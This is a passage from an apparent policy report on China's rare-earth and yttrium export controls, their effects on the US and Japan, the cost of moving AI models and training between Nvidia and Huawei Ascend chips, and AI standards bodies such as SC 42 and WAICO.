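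By contrast, China's exports of the controlled metals and compounds to the United States averaged 19.3 tonnes a month during the truce, from November 2025 to September 2026, down from 76.8 tonnes a month before the licences. *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026) takes these figures from a report by Sprott, an asset manager that sells a fund of rare-earth shares and so gains from talk of scarcity. However, the underlying customs data are public, and prices also suggest scarcity. Prices on 17 November 2026 were as follows.

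| Oxide | Price outside China, per kg | Price in China, per kg | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yttrium | $1,650 (North America) | about $9 | about 185 |
| Dysprosium | $4,875 (Europe) | about $220 | 22 |
| Terbium | $10,500 (Europe) | $944 | 11 |

In May 2025, at the height of the car industry's crisis, dysprosium oxide cost about $850 per kilogram in Europe. It now costs nearly six times as much, although the car factories are running. The likeliest explanation is that Beijing lets finished magnets through and holds back the ingredients. Consider the German company from the earlier example, whose magnets sell for $100 per kilogram and take about 23 grams of dysprosium oxide. In China that much oxide costs $5. In Europe it costs

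$$0.023 \times \$4{,}875 \approx \$112,$$

which is more than the price of the finished magnet. A carmaker with a licence will buy the magnet from China, and the German company will lose the order. Whether or not Beijing intends this, its licensing protects Chinese magnet makers from the foreign competitors that Western governments are trying to create.

American dependence on China is also larger than the trade figures show. *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths*, from Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, points out that the figures count only magnets imported as separate parts and miss those inside finished goods. If a server assembled in Mexico has Chinese magnets in its fans and disks, those magnets are not counted.

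Yttrium users have suffered most. *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (王, 2026), an article for the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that the heads of two North American coating companies told Reuters in February 2026 that they had stopped part of their production. One kept its last stocks for engine makers and turned away smaller and foreign customers. In May, Reuters reported that a large American company with military and civilian business was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue each month because it could not get Chinese licences, and the White House took up its case with Beijing. China shipped about 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide to the United States in March, none in May or June, and some again in July.

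### The controls on Japan

Japan has been hit harder than the United States, over a dispute unrelated to chips. In November 2025 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan might respond militarily if China attacked Taiwan. On 6 January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users and for any purpose that could strengthen Japan's armed forces. In February it barred such sales to 20 Japanese organisations and put 20 more on a watchlist. A Chinese spokesperson said the aim was to prevent Japan's "remilitarization", according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026).

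The rules allowed ordinary civilian trade to continue. Yet besides the 78 percent drop in rare-earth shipments over the first two months, Chinese exports of all controlled products fell by 43 percent, CSIS reports. China sent Japan 887 tonnes of yttrium oxide in the first nine months of 2025 and 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026, a fall of 98 percent. That trade had effectively stopped in November 2025, before the legal measure, according to Наумова (2026) in *FT*, which relays the Financial Times. Exporters' caution may explain part of the gap between the rule and its effect. 王 writes that some Chinese suppliers hold back even when they have a licence because they fear that a customer might pass the goods on to a restricted buyer.

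Other materials have partly recovered. In August, according to China Economic Review (2026), in *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue*, the country's purchases of foreign magnets were down 17 percent from a year earlier, rare-earth compounds 48 percent and unwrought tungsten 95 percent. Tungsten may matter a good deal because it is widely used in chipmaking (Ma, 2026, *Do China’s export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan’s AI chip supply chain?*).

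Japanese companies bought yttrium in South Korea, the United States and elsewhere instead, but total imports still fell by about 70 percent, to 294 tonnes. By September they were paying 64 times the price of a year earlier. Ramón Barúa, head of the mining company Aclara, thinks that much of the yttrium on sale outside China is Chinese material that traders stored before the controls. If so, Japan has been drawing on a stock that nobody is refilling. Officials and traders warned in October that supplies might last only a few months. Japan's industry minister denied this, but outsiders cannot check because the government keeps its reserves secret. *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026) reports that corporate filings in July already showed mineral shortages starting to affect the wider Japanese economy.

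Cutting Japan off from Chinese minerals probably harms AI more than cutting off any other country, because Japanese companies turn those minerals into parts and materials for chip factories everywhere. ETNews estimates that Japan processes close to half of the world's yttrium coating powder. South Korea can still import Chinese gallium under licence but has trouble getting the gallium nitride wafers that Japanese companies make from the metal.

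The controls have also hurt China. Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese materials company, opened a sales office in Shenyang in April. It planned to buy yttrium in China, turn it into coating material in Fukuoka and sell that to Chinese toolmakers. By August it had no coating material to spare for them. Beijing may accept this loss because it creates an opening for Mitsui's Chinese rivals. Certain finished coating powders need no export licence, according to 王, and several Chinese companies are now developing them for etchers. Companies whose powders pass toolmakers' tests during the shortage could keep those customers afterwards. China would then control another stage of the supply chain besides the raw material.

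### What a cutoff would cost

In 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would reduce US gross domestic product by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent. It calculated how far each metal's price would rise, then traced the effect through a table of what American industries buy from one another. In 2025 the Survey extended the method to 84 minerals. Samarium, lutetium, terbium and dysprosium were among those with the highest expected losses.

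A hundredth of a percent is small for an economy but large compared with the few million dollars the United States spends on gallium metal in a year. The estimate is probably too low, because the price of gallium rises by about 150 percent in the model, whereas gallium now costs twelve times as much outside China as inside it. The large company that Reuters described would lose more than $2 billion in revenue in a year from shortages of materials that hardly register in national statistics. Lost revenue is not the same as lost output, but the comparison shows how much harm one manufacturer can suffer without visibly changing the national total.

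Buyers evade China's mineral controls, as they do the chip controls. After China banned sales of antimony to the United States in December 2024, American imports from Thailand and Mexico jumped, and much of that material was almost certainly Chinese. Yttrium prices suggest that evasion is much less common when supply is short worldwide.

### The dispute of 2010

China had also restricted rare-earth exports in July 2010, when it cut its yearly quota by about 40 percent. That September, a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan arrested the captain. Traders then reported that shipments to Japan had stopped, and deliveries did not return to normal for about two months. Beijing denied ordering an embargo. In 2023, Simon Evenett and Johannes Fritz re-examined the Japanese customs data and found no clear drop that an embargo would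 explain, so the quota cut may have done more damage than the dispute.

Buyers panicked in either case. Prices rose tenfold, by some estimates that Camba cites, and peaked in the summer of 2011. They lost most of that gain within about two years as manufacturers ran down their stocks and learned to use less. The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged the quotas at the World Trade Organization and won in 2014, and China abolished them the next year.

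Japan's government set aside 100 billion yen for new mines, recycling, stockpiles and research into substitutes. In 2011, a state agency and the trading company Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas in return for a long-term share of its output. Japanese manufacturers also redesigned products. In 2016, Honda and Daido Steel introduced a hybrid-car motor whose magnets contained no heavy rare earths. Japan's dependence on China for rare earths fell from around 90 percent to around 60 percent.

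The remaining 60 percent included almost all of the heavy rare earths. Sojitz received its first dysprosium and terbium from Lynas in October 2025, fifteen years after the dispute, and it still has no yttrium.

The American response to China's 2010 export restrictions failed. Molycorp spent more than a billion dollars reopening and expanding its Mountain Pass mine while prices were high. Prices fell before the new plant was working properly, and the company went bankrupt in 2015, which still makes private investors wary.

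Laura Alfaro, Harald Fadinger, Jan Schymik and Gede Virananda also studied whether the episode moved innovation out of China. In a 2025 working paper, they used a language model to sort patents related to rare earths and found that, after China restricted exports, industries outside China that use a lot of these metals patented and exported more than industries that use few. They attribute this to the lack of substitutes. Because a motor maker can't simply switch to another metal when dysprosium is scarce, a way to make the same motor with half as much becomes very valuable.

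This is good evidence that the restrictions backfired on Chinese industry, but Japan also subsidised such research heavily in the same years, so scarcity was not the only cause. The innovation also took place mostly among the users of rare earths. It helped them use less material but did not add refining capacity, which is why Japan could have better magnets than in 2010 and still run out of yttrium.

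### New supply and its dates

Governments are spending far more this time. Five American departments and agencies have committed over $7.3 billion to rare earths, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. MP Materials has received $550 million and USA Rare Earth $1.6 billion, according to FDD. But new commitments by the American agency that finances projects abroad fell from nearly $12 billion in the 2024 fiscal year to $3.5 billion in 2025, which FDD blames on staff shortages and cuts.

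| Project | Product | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lynas, Malaysia | dysprosium and terbium | since 2025 |
| USA Rare Earth, Colorado | yttrium oxide | test batches since November 2026 |
| Iluka, Western Australia | light and heavy oxides | planned for 2027 |
| Lynas, Malaysia | yttrium | planned for 2028 |
| Solvay, France, with ore from Brazil | heavy rare earths including yttrium | first ore expected in 2028 |
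| MP Materials, Texas | magnets, at a second and larger factory | planned from 2028 |
| Arafura in Australia, REEtec in Norway and others | mostly light rare earths | by the early 2030s |

Opening new mines is easier than replacing China's capacity to process what they produce. Steenkampskraal, a South African mine that expects to sell its first concentrate in early 2027, has found its buyers in China. USA Rare Earth's Brazilian mine began commercial shipments in November 2026, but it ships a mixed carbonate from which another company must separate the yttrium. The consultancy CRU estimates that China has about 99 percent of the world's capacity to separate heavy rare earths. A new refinery also has to show that its product meets customers' requirements. The first yttrium oxide from Colorado is for preliminary testing, after which the producer has to adjust its process and get the material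 certified.

Some companies are trying to cover several stages of production. Energy Fuels, which processes rare earths in Utah, bought the German magnet maker VAC for $1.9 billion (Evelyn, 2026, *Energy Fuels acquires German magnet maker VAC for $1.9 bln*). Gallium may be quicker to replace than the heavy rare earths. In August the Pentagon put $174 million into a gallium plant at an Australian alumina refinery. The plant should produce 100 tonnes a year, about a ninth of current world output.

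### Price floors

Banks want to know what a refinery's oxide will sell for in ten years before they finance it, so high prices today are not enough to get one built. If China relaxed its licensing, yttrium could fall from $1,650 to about $9 within months. Governments have therefore started to guarantee minimum prices, a protection Molycorp did not have.

The Pentagon guarantees MP Materials a minimum price of $110 per kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. If the market price is $95, the Pentagon pays the remaining $15. MP received only $8.1 million this way in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests the market price was close to the minimum. By October, Lynas had minimum prices for more than half of its output, partly through its Japanese partners. USA Rare Earth has a 15-year contract with minimum prices for neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium.

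That contract has no price floor for yttrium, the metal in shortest supply. 王 explains that carmakers will want magnets for decades, while the high price of yttrium depends on Chinese policy and could disappear if that policy changes. This reasoning is sound for a company, but a government worried about chipmaking should guarantee a price for yttrium because private investors will not enter the market without one. Even a floor at ten times the Chinese price would cost only tens of millions of dollars a year, since the 887 tonnes that Japan bought in nine months of 2025 cost about $8 million at Chinese prices.

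Mining companies that rely on the stock market have a harder time raising money. Sprott's fund of rare-earth companies outside China lost 30 percent of its value between the end of September and late November. A company whose shares have fallen has to sell more of them to pay for the same plant.

### Whether China can use the weapon again

Camba calls China's control of rare earths a "single-use weapon" because he expects the leverage to fade once Beijing has used it. The record since 2010 supports him on neodymium and praseodymium. China has not required export licences for either, perhaps because Lynas and MP Materials would gain so much if it did. Its leverage over dysprosium and terbium is weakening too, since Lynas already produces them and several projects are due before 2030.

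For rare earths as a whole, the claim is wrong, or at least premature. China restricted them in 2010, in April 2025 and again in January 2026. The last restriction badly hurt Japan, the country that had tried longest to protect itself, because it had prepared for a shortage of magnet metals but ran short of a coating material. The seventeen elements have separate uses and markets, some of them tiny, so a refinery that ends dependence on China for one element can leave a country dependent for another, and China can restrict whichever element nobody else yet refines.

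China can also make its leverage last by using it sparingly. A complete ban on magnet exports would have kept car factories closed and pushed governments to build their own plants urgently. Under licensing, Beijing can relieve the largest buyers by exporting record quantities of magnets while withholding the oxides that competing magnet makers need. Beijing can also end a shortage after foreign producers have spent their money on plants but before they have secured customers. Low prices hurt Molycorp at that stage, whether or not anyone in Beijing planned it.

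Price floors are the best reason to expect a different result this time, but they cover only the magnet metals. On present plans, China's power to stop car factories should therefore weaken noticeably between 2028 and the early 2030s. Its hold on yttrium will last until at least 2028, and longer if Chinese exports resume and the price collapses before Lynas and Solvay start production.

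## Whether Chinese and American AI systems are becoming incompatible

How incompatible Chinese and American AI systems are depends on what a developer wants to move between them. Developers can now move a finished AI model from American to Chinese chips within days. Moving the software that trains models takes far more work, and the result usually runs slower.

Incompatibility is the cost of moving a job from one system to the other:

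$$\text{cost of moving} = E + (s - 1) \times B$$

*E* is the engineering cost of getting the job running on the new system, *B* is what the job cost on the old system, and *s* is the new running cost divided by the old one. Suppose a training run costs $10 million on Nvidia chips and would cost 50 percent more on Huawei's Ascend chips. Moving it costs $5 million plus the engineering. A large developer can spread *E* over thousands of chips, but for a small one *E* may exceed the whole computing bill. If someone has already done the work and published the code, *E* falls for everyone.

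### From chip instructions to finished models

| Layer | Nvidia | Huawei | What a developer has to change | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip instructions | many small threads | rows of numbers | compile again, redesign the fastest routines | none |
| Low-level software | CUDA | CANN | rewrite custom routines | TileLang, FlagOS |
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch with an adapter, or MindSpore | little for PyTorch, much for MindSpore | Huawei's adapter |
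| Links between chips | 72 chips, very fast | 384 or more, slower | divide the model among the chips differently | libraries with matching commands |
| Number formats | 8-bit and 4-bit | 8-bit and 4-bit | convert the parameters and test again | shared formats |
| Finished model | file of parameters | the same file | nothing, if the serving software knows the design | vLLM |

A program compiled for an Nvidia chip cannot run on an Ascend chip. Nvidia's chips run thousands of small threads that follow the same instructions but can each fetch data from a different place. Huawei's Ascend 910C applies each instruction to a whole row of numbers, so programmers have to line up the data first. This works well for multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers, but badly for sparse attention, in which a model consults only selected pieces of a long text. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from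 the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute on training with 910Cs, found that the chips' matrix units were busy over 90 percent of the time during matrix multiplication, while the units that do other arithmetic were busy less than 10 percent of the time during sparse attention. Huawei says its newer Ascend 950 supports both styles, which should make Nvidia routines easier to adapt.

Few programmers write chip instructions themselves. They rely on low-level software, mainly a compiler and a library of kernels, which are short routines for operations such as multiplying two matrices. Nvidia released its version, CUDA, in 2007, and Huawei released CANN in 2018. If a model uses only operations that both libraries contain, developers can move it between the two companies' chips without rewriting anything at this level. They do have to rewrite any custom kernels written to make new kinds of models run fast.

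TileLang lets programmers write these kernels once, and a compiler translates them for each chip. DeepSeek released Ascend support for TileLang and several of its own libraries in September 2026 (Shan and Patel, 2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*). FlagOS, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, connects 35 chips from 21 makers and can adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*). Programmers usually still have to tune a translated kernel for each chip to make it fast.

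Most AI developers write their programs in PyTorch, a free framework that Meta created, and leave the kernels to the layer below. Huawei's adapter passes PyTorch's operations on to CANN. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes an image model that its developers trained and served entirely on Ascend chips. They redirected every call meant for CUDA by adding one line, but they had to rebuild the part that sends each piece of data to a few specialised sections of the model, because the Nvidia version used a custom kernel. Developers who switch to Huawei's own framework, MindSpore, have to rewrite much more.

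The speed of the links between chips affects how a developer divides a large model among them. Epoch AI puts the link speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 900 GB/s within a group of 72 and 100 GB/s outside it, while Huawei's current system offers 400 GB/s among 384 chips. A division that suits one system can leave chips in the other waiting for data. But the two systems have closely equivalent commands for exchanging data, and one cluster can combine both kinds of chip. Ant Group trained its Ling model on a mixture of Nvidia, Huawei Ascend and Cambricon chips, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025).

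Chinese and American AI chips differ less in their number formats than they appear to. In 2025 DeepSeek said the 8-bit format of its V3.1 model was meant for "next-gen domestic chips", but the format also suits Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It gives each small block of numbers a shared multiplier that has to be a power of two, and Blackwell uses the same kind of multiplier. Chipmakers also have formats of their own, such as Nvidia's NVFP4 and Huawei's HiF8. Converting a model between formats mostly means rounding its parameters, but the developer then has to check that the model's answers have not become worse.

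A finished model is a file of parameters and a description of how to combine them, and neither is tied to a particular chip. To answer users, the model also needs serving software that supports its design. vLLM, a widely used free program for this, has a version for Huawei's Ascend chips.

### Serving a DeepSeek model on Ascend

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes how a team in Shenzhen moved DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, to a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. The model's 8-bit version occupies about 300 gigabytes, and the software could split one copy across at most eight chips, so the team ran two copies side by side. The team also installed a version that could interpret images, which took up 540 gigabytes and had to run in two stages across all 16 chips.

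Getting both versions to work took twelve changes to Huawei's edition of vLLM. Some faults let the program start normally but crashed it when the first real request arrived. One silently corrupted the model's calculations, and the team could find faults like that only by comparing results with a trusted version. The team also switched off several features meant to increase speed. The chips still failed at irregular intervals, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. The text model handled about four streams of requests well, but its total output fell with six.

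Both models eventually worked correctly, and the image version scored at least as well on two tests as in its original software. Yu concludes that engineering, rather than hardware, made up most of the cost, so *E* in the formula above was large. Yu had chosen two difficult models and an early version of the software, and expected later releases to fix several of the faults. vLLM's *Release Notes* have since listed full support for DeepSeek-V4 on the Ascend 950, including repairs to the two-stage method that had caused Yu much trouble.

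DeepSeek has now done much of this work for others. In October 2026 it published DeepInfer, the software behind its own services, which supports both Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026)). On 1 December it added the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). The model typically starts to answer in 277 milliseconds, even when the input is about 98,000 tokens (word fragments) long.

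DeepSeek's revenue figures allow a rough comparison of running costs. Each of its Huawei Ascend 950 chips earns $17.60 an hour at off-peak prices (Chu, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, 2026). In October, DeepSeek gave a figure of $38 per GPU, the usual name for chips like Nvidia's (ServerNews, *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*, 2026). The Ascend figure is 46 percent of that. If the GPUs were Nvidia Blackwells, this is close to the 50 percent ratio of the chips' memory speeds (4,000 GB/s to 8,000 GB/s), and memory speed often limits how fast a chip can serve a model. The match could be a coincidence, since the two workloads may have differed. If it holds, the gap comes mainly from Huawei's weaker hardware, and its software adds little to the cost of serving this model.

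New models also run on Chinese chips sooner than they used to. In early 2025, the cloud company SiliconFlow showed DeepSeek's R1 running on Huawei's Ascend chips a couple of weeks after the model's release. That September, Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon all had software ready for DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp around its launch, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Training on Ascend

Training a model is harder to move to a different type of chip than serving one. Both calculate forwards, from input to output, but training also calculates backwards to work out how to change each parameter, which needs separate kernels. Training can also require thousands of chips to work in step for weeks, so one faulty chip can halt the rest. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a single run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according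 to Epoch AI.

In *TrainBridge*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much speed programs lose in such a move. They moved small training programs written for Nvidia's H100 to the Ascend 910C, using at most eight chips. An AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then tuned the moved programs for 8 to 18 hours.

| Training job | Time on Ascend after a first port (H100 = 1) | After tuning by AI agents |
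|---|---|---|
| Four image and language programs, average | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 27 versions of a language-model speed contest, average | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The 910C's rated arithmetic speed is about 76 percent of the H100's, so the hardware alone would explain a running time about 1.3 times as long. Most of the remaining gap came from compilation. In one contest program, PyTorch's compiler merged many small steps into a few large ones and cut the H100's time from 338 seconds to 128. On Ascend the compiler could not produce a working version of the whole program, and the first port took 563 seconds, about 1.7 times the H100's time without the compiler.

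The agents removed much of this gap in under a day, with little human labour. If AI continues to get better at programming, *E* should fall for every pair of chips, and CUDA will protect Nvidia less. But the agents study how Nvidia's software speeds up the same program, so anyone using this method still needs an Nvidia chip and a good CUDA version of the program to copy from.

Larger jobs add the problem of dividing a model among many more chips. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, further training on about 1,000 Ascend chips, according to a Shenzhen government account cited in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). With the standard published settings, the chips did useful arithmetic at only 11.67 percent of their peak speed and spent more than half of the working time exchanging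 data. The institute raised the speed to 34.22 percent of peak by dividing the model differently and rewriting the slowest kernels. With the standard settings, the same work would have needed nearly three times as many chips.

For comparison, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent of peak speed for a model trained on Nvidia's B300. That is about 470 trillion useful operations a second, against about 260 trillion for the 910C, so Ascend's higher percentage does not make it the better choice. A slower chip can more easily reach a high percentage of its peak. The models and the kind of training also differed.

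In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training. Training on Chinese chips has made clear progress since then. In December, China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, a 285-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips with MindSpore. Engineers had adapted the model's architecture to the chips, which are better at matrix multiplication than at other arithmetic. This and other tuning made training 15 to 30 percent faster. ByteDance says it has also completed the main training of its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips.

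DeepSeek reportedly plans to return to Ascend for V5 in 2027, using the 950 (Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). Shan and Patel expect the company to rely mainly on Huawei's system by 2028 or even 2027, and consider that system already mature. Epoch AI judges CANN to be years behind CUDA. These views are partly compatible, because Shan and Patel examined software that DeepSeek's engineers had tuned for DeepSeek's models, whereas most of the faults Yu described came from combinations of features that nobody had tested. CANN can therefore be good enough for a leading developer with Huawei's help and still frustrate other developers.

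### A boundary around Nvidia

The same difficulties arise between American chips. DeepSeek-V4 also ran badly at first on chips from AMD, an American company whose software differs from CUDA. AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times faster within 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis, the research firm that also published Shan and Patel's article. Google, the largest single owner of AI computing power, relies heavily on chips it designs itself, which cannot run CUDA either. The United States thus already has several incompatible families of AI chips, but AMD and Google are not regarded as belonging to rival blocs.

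Export controls changed who does the work of making AI software compatible with both Nvidia and Huawei chips, because they gave Chinese developers a reason to work on CANN, Huawei's software for its Ascend chips. A developer who has both Nvidia and Ascend chips needs software that runs on both. Partial scarcity of Nvidia chips therefore encourages portable software, while a complete cutoff would eventually leave Chinese developers with less reason to maintain Nvidia versions.

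### What Jin and colleagues found

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between American policy and Chinese interest in open models. They counted forks on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes to use or change it. They compared activity around four events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

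Compared with the week before each event, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among developers the study associates with China and by 0.012 among those it associates with the United States. The Chinese increase was about twelve times the American one but still small, at roughly one extra fork per project every seven weeks. It was largest around the controls on advanced chips. The study also compared language-model projects with other projects, to separate interest in AI from a general increase in Chinese activity.

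Jin and colleagues describe these results as an association, and for several reasons the results do not prove that the controls caused the increase.

- The study infers a developer's country from the hour of the fork. It assigns everything up to and including hour 17 to China and the rest to the United States. GitHub's public records use Greenwich time, and on that clock the "Chinese" hours include the whole European working day and the morning in New York.
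- Other events fell in the same weeks. DeepSeek published V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's controls, and its first coding model two weeks after those of October 2023. Developers may have been reacting to the new models.
- The week before the controls of 7 October 2022 was China's National Day holiday, so Chinese activity would have risen afterwards anyway. The comparison with other projects should remove some of this effect, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 do not include that correction.
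- China was promoting open-source software well before 2022, including in its five-year plan of 2021.

The study also found that China published more papers on saving computing power after 2022, relative to the United States. But it compares numbers of papers, not shares, and China was publishing more AI papers of most kinds.

The study's more direct evidence on incompatibility comes from a search of research paper titles and abstracts for three Western families of open models (Llama, Mistral and Gemma) and two Chinese ones (Qwen and DeepSeek). American and Chinese researchers mentioned the Chinese models at similar rates. Authors at 46 companies somewhat preferred models from their company's home country but used both countries' models. Chinese developers also made heavy use of American open models.

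American patents, by contrast, often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suggest that lawyers and compliance officers discourage companies from naming Chinese models, so that patents understate how much American companies use them. Timing may be a simpler explanation. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, so most of those public by mid-2026 were filed before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese models famous in January 2025. If companies are hiding their use of Chinese models, the gap should persist in patents published in 2027. Either way, the gap reflects what companies disclose, since Chinese models run on American chips without difficulty.

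### Chinese models on American chips

Chinese and American AI systems remain compatible enough that an American start-up can download a Chinese open-weight model, run it on Nvidia chips in Virginia and sell the result to American customers. Hugging Face reports that Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, said in 2025 that a significant portion of American start-ups were building on such models. Nvidia engineers have also helped outside programmers improve the software that runs DeepSeek-V4 on the company's chips.

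A model trained entirely on Ascend chips could still run on other hardware, because its parameters are only numbers. Xing4.1's design suits Huawei's hardware, so it might run less efficiently elsewhere, and an Nvidia user would need PyTorch code for it. These are much smaller obstacles than having to retrain the model.

The hardest models to move are American. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their best models secret, so nobody in China can lawfully run them on Huawei's Ascend chips. Improving Huawei's CANN software would not remove this barrier, because it comes from ownership and access rules.

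### Whether openness joins the systems or spreads a Chinese one

People who see open-weight models as a link between Chinese and American AI systems point out that the developer cannot withdraw copies already downloaded. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government holding a model's parameters controls the model's capabilities without depending on a supplier. A hospital in Ohio that had downloaded Qwen could keep using that version on Nvidia chips even if Alibaba stopped releasing models. But models become outdated quickly, and the hospital would still depend on somebody for the next one.

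The opposing view is that free models draw users into a Chinese system, much as Google's free Android software drew in phone makers and app developers. Jin and colleagues make this comparison, and the Chinese commentator Huang Haifeng told Chu that Chinese models are driving adoption of Chinese chips. Epoch AI describes how this could reinforce itself. Developers who run demanding models on Huawei's Ascend chips expose faults in its CANN software, Huawei fixes them, and the better software attracts more developers.

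Android is a poor comparison for AI models, because an Android app needs an Android phone, while a company that builds a product on Qwen can usually switch to another model after some testing. Even Yu's service on Ascend accepted requests in a format OpenAI had introduced, so a program written for an American model could have used the service with few changes.

DeepInfer makes Nvidia and Huawei chips more interchangeable, which mostly helps Huawei because Nvidia already had the users. Any tool that works well with both Nvidia's CUDA software and Huawei's CANN therefore reduces the leverage that the United States gets from shared software, even as it makes two closed technical systems less likely.

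DeepSeek's release of V5 will be a useful test of whether Chinese and American AI systems are becoming incompatible. If DeepSeek published fast code only for Huawei's Ascend chips, foreign users would have to write the Nvidia version themselves or buy Ascend chips. Most could not buy them, because Huawei cannot yet make enough for China. For now, a Chinese developer that wants users abroad has to keep its models running well on American chips.

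## Standards bodies, safety rules and access to models

Governments can also separate AI systems by imposing rival technical standards or blocking each other's models. There is little sign of rival standards. American and Chinese engineers still write AI standards in the same committee, and China's own standards borrow from that committee's work. Access to models is much more divided, but censorship and security fears explain most of that division better than chip controls do.

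### How a committee makes a standard

CUDA became a standard because programmers adopted it, and Nvidia can change it whenever it likes. A formal standard is a document that a recognised body drafts, votes on and publishes for anyone to follow. The main committee for AI standards is SC 42, which ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations in Geneva, run jointly. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and its Chinese counterpart, SAC.

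A member proposes a standard, and the others vote on whether to start work. The committee then gives the project to a working group of experts, many of them from companies. In October 2024, for instance, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) approved a joint group to write guidance on schemes for certifying AI systems. The experts revise their draft until the members vote on it. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Each country has one vote, so neither the United States nor China can pass or block a standard by itself.

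Companies can ignore a formal standard unless a law, a contract or a big customer requires it. But under World Trade Organization rules, governments should generally base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Most of SC 42's standards cover matters such as vocabulary, risk management and testing, and would not help anyone run a CUDA program on Huawei's chips.

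### Committees with both countries in them

ANSI provides the secretariat of SC 42, which was created in 2017 and has produced 59 standards, according to ISO. China participates actively. Indiplomacy reports that more than 250 experts and representatives from over 35 countries, including the United States and China, were due to attend the committee's April 2026 meeting in Singapore. The agenda included a Singaporean proposal for testing generative AI with benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, met in São Paulo in May and listed the United States, China and Russia among its 25 participating members.

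Export controls could have broken up joint work on technical standards. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American companies feared that discussing technology with Huawei's engineers at a standards meeting would count as an unlicensed export. Some stayed away, which left Huawei with more influence. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote an exception for standards work in 2020 and widened it in 2022.

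The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, also writes AI standards. Its members are governments, although companies can join the technical work. Chinese companies have sometimes taken proposals to the ITU that Western engineers would have resisted in other standards bodies. In 2019 Huawei and its partners proposed that the ITU redesign the internet's basic protocol. American and European opponents said the redesign would make state control easier, and the ITU did not adopt it. The United States is a member of the ITU, and the ITU and SC 42 can see each other's documents, so the ITU does not belong to a Chinese camp.

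### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also built its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 and warned of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. At least seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

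China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes a choice between an open and inclusive path led by China and an American-led path centred on export controls. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, calls the organisation (WAICO) a push to shape AI governance outside the United Nations system. Yet UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi announced in 2023.

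WAICO does not fit the definition of a bloc well, because a country can join it without leaving anything else. Brazil, for example, signed two months after it hosted the parent committee of SC 42. The most specific benefit offered so far is Xi's promise of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. An international standard typically takes about three years to write, so it is too early to know whether WAICO will produce technical standards that compete with those of ISO and IEC.

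The United States has its own preferred groups. It helped set up an international network of government institutes that test advanced AI. The members Belfield (2024) lists in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* were all American allies or partners, such as Britain, Japan and Singapore.

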